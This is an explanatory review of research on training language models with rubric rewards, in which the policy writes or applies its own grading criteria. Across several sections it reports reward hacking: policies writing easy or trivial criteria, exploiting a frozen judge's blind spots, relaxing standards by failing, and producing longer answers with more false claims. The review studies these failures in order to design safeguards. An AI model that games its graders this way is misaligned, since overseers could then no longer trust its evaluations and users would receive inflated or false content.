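*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ties self-written criteria to correct answers in mathematics. The policy writes criteria for its own reasoning, and a separate frozen model applies them. A criterion counts only if meeting it correlates above 0.2 with reaching the correct answer across attempts at the same problem. This rule excludes criteria that every attempt meets, but it can still admit an irrelevant one, such as "avoids long explanations", if the correct attempts happen to be short.

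### Reference rubrics and a frozen screen

Most open-ended tasks have no verified outcome to train on. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the policy writes a rubric and then an answer in one output, as in the carbon dioxide example. A separately trained, frozen judge scores the answer on both this rubric and a reference rubric from an existing dataset. The reward is

$$R = 0.3\,R_{\text{reference}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{self}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}}$$

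The format term is highest when the policy writes ten criteria, and it falls to zero at five or fifteen. Yu and colleagues added it because the policy could otherwise earn a high score with a few trivial criteria.

They also trained versions without the reference rubrics or without the self-score. They measured the quality of the policy's rubrics by giving them to another judge and recording how often it picked the better answer.

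| Reward | Instruction following | Open-ended tasks | Judge's accuracy with the policy's rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.2 | – | 71.7% |
| Reference rubrics only | 56.8 | 47.8 | 74.6% |
| Self-written rubrics only | 57.2 | 43.0 | 68.1% |
| Both | 57.9 | 50.1 | 73.6% |

Without the reference rubrics, the policy followed instructions almost as well, but its rubrics became less useful than they were before training, and its score on open-ended tasks was seven points lower. A developer who tested only instruction following would have missed both problems.

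Yu and colleagues conclude that a policy could improve using only its own rubrics. Their experiment is an easy test of that idea, because the judge stayed frozen, the format term still set a target number of criteria based on the reference rubrics, and the best results came after only about 90 steps. When they removed that target but kept the reference rubrics, the policy wrote 4.5 criteria per open-ended task instead of 8.3, and its score fell from 50.1 to 45.6. The target prevents short rubrics, but a policy could still write ten easy criteria.

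*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) removes the policy's direct incentive to write easy criteria by rewarding it separately for writing criteria and for answering. (The unrelated *EvoRubrics* uses a separate model to write criteria.) The policy writes eight answers, reads them, and proposes four sets of new criteria to add to a fixed base rubric. A frozen copy of the initial policy rejects criteria that contain errors, demand something unsupported or repeat others, and GPT-OSS-120B applies the rest. As a writer, the policy earns reward for criteria that pass this screen, distinguish between the answers and agree with the other sets, but not for high scores on the answers.

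The team also trained an 8-billion-parameter policy without the screen. Three annotators checked the final criteria for 20 medical prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policies on two medical benchmarks:

| Measure | Untrained | With the screen | Without the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid criteria | – | 5.1% | 39.1% |
| Criteria with factual errors | – | 2.5% | 15.6% |
| HealthBench | 34.2 | 45.1 | 43.1 |
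| LLMEval-Med | 49.3 | 53.8 | 47.8 |

Without the screen, the policy ended below its starting score on LLMEval-Med, a Chinese benchmark. The harm hardly showed in its HealthBench score, even though more than a third of the criteria were invalid.

This is strong evidence for checking self-written criteria, but it doesn't show that the checker must be frozen, because the screening model didn't change along with the policy in any run. A frozen copy also can't catch mistakes that the initial policy would have made. Rewarding agreement between the sets doesn't help with those mistakes either, since the same policy writes every set.

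A policy can also write its rubrics between rounds of training. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the policy searches for evidence on each prompt and turns it into criteria, which a judge model then applies. After the first round with self-written rubrics, the policy did better on tests of expert reasoning than one trained on GPT-5's rubrics, but worse on research tasks. Later rounds recovered much of that loss. A developer who tests after only one round could therefore overrate or underrate self-written rubrics, depending on which skill they measure.

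### The policy as its own judge

At Meta, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the initial policy as the judge. Another model extracted research goals and ten criteria per goal from published papers. The judge had the criteria but the policy did not, which made judging a plan easier than writing one. A criterion counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan also broke none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and avoiding unnecessary cost.

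Stronger evaluators confirmed the gains, but only early in training. The self-graded score kept rising throughout, but Claude Sonnet 4's score began to diverge from it after about step 120. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100. Machine-learning experts preferred its plans to the untrained model's in 70% of comparisons. Three frontier models also scored the trained policies higher in machine learning, medicine and other sciences.

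The experts found the trained model's plans more feasible in only 36.4% of comparisons. This matches a disagreement between the two judges during training, when the frozen copy rated the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort while Claude rated them as getting worse. Since the copy was frozen, it can't have become more lenient, so the policy was exploiting a weakness that the judge had from the start, as other policies did with GPT-4o-mini.

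The criteria from papers also seem to help. Claude judged that a 4-billion-parameter policy met 29.7% of the criteria after training with the full method, and 20.9% after training with a judge that had only the general guidelines. However, Claude graded with the same kind of paper-based criteria, which favors the policy that trained on them.

In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) let the judge change with the policy. They trained Qwen3-32B on HealthBench prompts and used its current weights to grade its answers against the physicians' criteria. Using the policy as its own judge shortened each training step by up to 30%. GPT-4.1 graded the results on the harder part of HealthBench. Before this training, the model scored 14.7%. A policy trained with a frozen judge scored 44.6%, and two policies that judged themselves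 during training scored 48.6% and 50.0%.

The judge did not visibly become more lenient during training. Ye and colleagues tested it on a fixed set of answers that physicians had labeled, and its agreement with the physicians did not fall. It probably helped that physicians had written the criteria, so the policy couldn't make them easier, and that the method never rewarded the verdicts themselves.

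That test doesn't cover the long answers the policy learned to write. Their length rose to the limit, and their communication quality fell. Qwen3-32B also scored its own answers generously from the start. Before training, it gave them 28.8%, nearly twice the score GPT-4.1 gave them.

The judge also kept learning in Kimi K2, a much larger model from Moonshot AI. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model first learned from preference data how to judge answers. During reinforcement learning, it compared pairs of its own answers to open-ended prompts, using rubrics for the company's core values, rubrics against reward hacking, and human-written rubrics for particular situations.

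To keep this critic accurate, Moonshot AI continually updated it on the policy's attempts at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. If the policy started writing confident but wrong solutions, the critic would be trained on examples of them marked as wrong. It would get no such correction for flattery in an essay, because no program can check for that. Moonshot AI reports that the critic's judgment of open-ended answers also improved, but gives no comparison with a critic that lacked these updates.

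### Learning from a rubric without a judge

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) trains the policy without a judge. It trains on a comparison between writing with and without the rubric in view, like the one behind the self-internalization gap.

The policy, called the student, sees only the prompt and writes one answer. A frozen copy of the initial model, the teacher, sees the prompt, the rubric and the student's answer up to each token, and assigns probabilities to the next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If $D$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and the answer $y$ has $T$ tokens, the loss for prompt $q$ and rubric $R$ is

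$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid q, y_{<t}),\; \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid q, R, y_{<t})\big)$$

Suppose the student has written "the white solid is". A teacher whose rubric mentions calcium carbonate might give "calcium" a probability of 0.9 as the next word, while the student gives it 0.5. The update raises the student's probability for that word, whereas a GRPO reward applies to the whole answer.

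Across four small models, self-distillation raised scores by an average of 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. GRPO needed about a million calls to the judge for the medical run, while self-distillation needed none. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, GRPO matched self-distillation in medicine and beat it in science (39.2 to 35.9) for the one policy tested.

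Without a judge, some exploits disappear, but others remain:

| Exploit | GRPO with a judge | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that misleads the judge | Can raise the reward | No judge to mislead |
| Several easy criteria in place of an important one | Can raise the reward under a weighted sum | No sum to exploit |
| A false claim that no criterion covers | No penalty | No penalty from the rubric |
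| A criterion that demands something false | Rewarded if an answer happens to include it | The teacher may encourage it directly |

With the setup in the last row, a faulty criterion could do more harm than under GRPO, because a teacher that reads the rubric can make the student more likely to write a false statement, even one the student has never written.

False claims did increase in medicine, though less than under GRPO. A model extracted and checked the claims in answers to 300 HealthBench prompts:

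| Policy | Claims per answer | Share that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.8 | 30.5% |
| After self-distillation | 25.8 | 35.1% |
| After GRPO | 38.4 | 45.1% |

There were roughly 5 false claims per answer before training, 9 after self-distillation and 17 after GRPO. Removing the judge therefore seems to help, but a rubric that mostly asks for more content can still lead to longer, less accurate answers. The teacher also limits how much the student can improve, because it is only the initial model given the rubric.

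The gains may not be easy to reproduce. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran self-distillation as a baseline in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*, the average score over seven benchmarks fell from 45.4 to 43.7 for a 4-billion-parameter policy and from 50.5 to 49.5 for an 8-billion-parameter one. They were comparing self-distillation with their own method, on different benchmarks, so they may not have used the best settings for it.

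Their own method, CoCA, uses a frozen judge again. It distills only when an answer written with the rubric in view scores clearly higher than the policy's best unaided answer. CoCA averaged 61.9 and 66.4 for the two policies. But it also relaxes criteria that the policy fails even with the rubric in view, so the policy can lower the standard it is held to by failing.

### What stays outside the policy's control

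The designs that improved their policies all kept some part of the reward or teaching signal out of the policy's control:

| Design | Role of the policy's current weights | Outside their control | Effect of removing an outside part |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERA | Write and apply criteria | Labeled outcomes | 51.1% instead of 60.3% in coordination, with untrained rubrics |
| Think-with-Rubrics | Write criteria | Reference rubrics and judge | Worse criteria and open-ended answers without reference rubrics |
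| EvoRubric | Write criteria | Base rubric, frozen screen and judge | 39.1% invalid criteria without the screen |
| Co-scientist training | Neither | Criteria from papers and frozen judge | 20.9% of criteria met instead of 29.7%, without criteria from papers |
| Ye and colleagues' self-judging policy | Apply criteria | Physicians' criteria | Not tested |
| Kimi K2 | Apply criteria | Checkable tasks and human-written rubrics | Not reported |
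| Self-distillation | Neither | Rubric and frozen teacher | Not tested |

These parts prevent different failures. A frozen copy can't become more lenient, but the policy can still learn to exploit its existing errors, as it did in the co-scientist project. Verified outcomes expose criteria that don't track success, but only where someone can check success. Rubrics written outside the policy stop it from choosing easier requirements, but the verdicts can still be wrong.

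The judge doesn't always need to be frozen. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, a changing judge worked better than a frozen one when the criteria were fixed and the verdicts earned no reward. There is no comparable result for a policy that writes its own criteria. Even the version of Think-with-Rubrics without reference rubrics had a frozen judge and a target for the number of criteria, so it's unclear how far a policy would lower its standards if nothing outside it checked the criteria it wrote.
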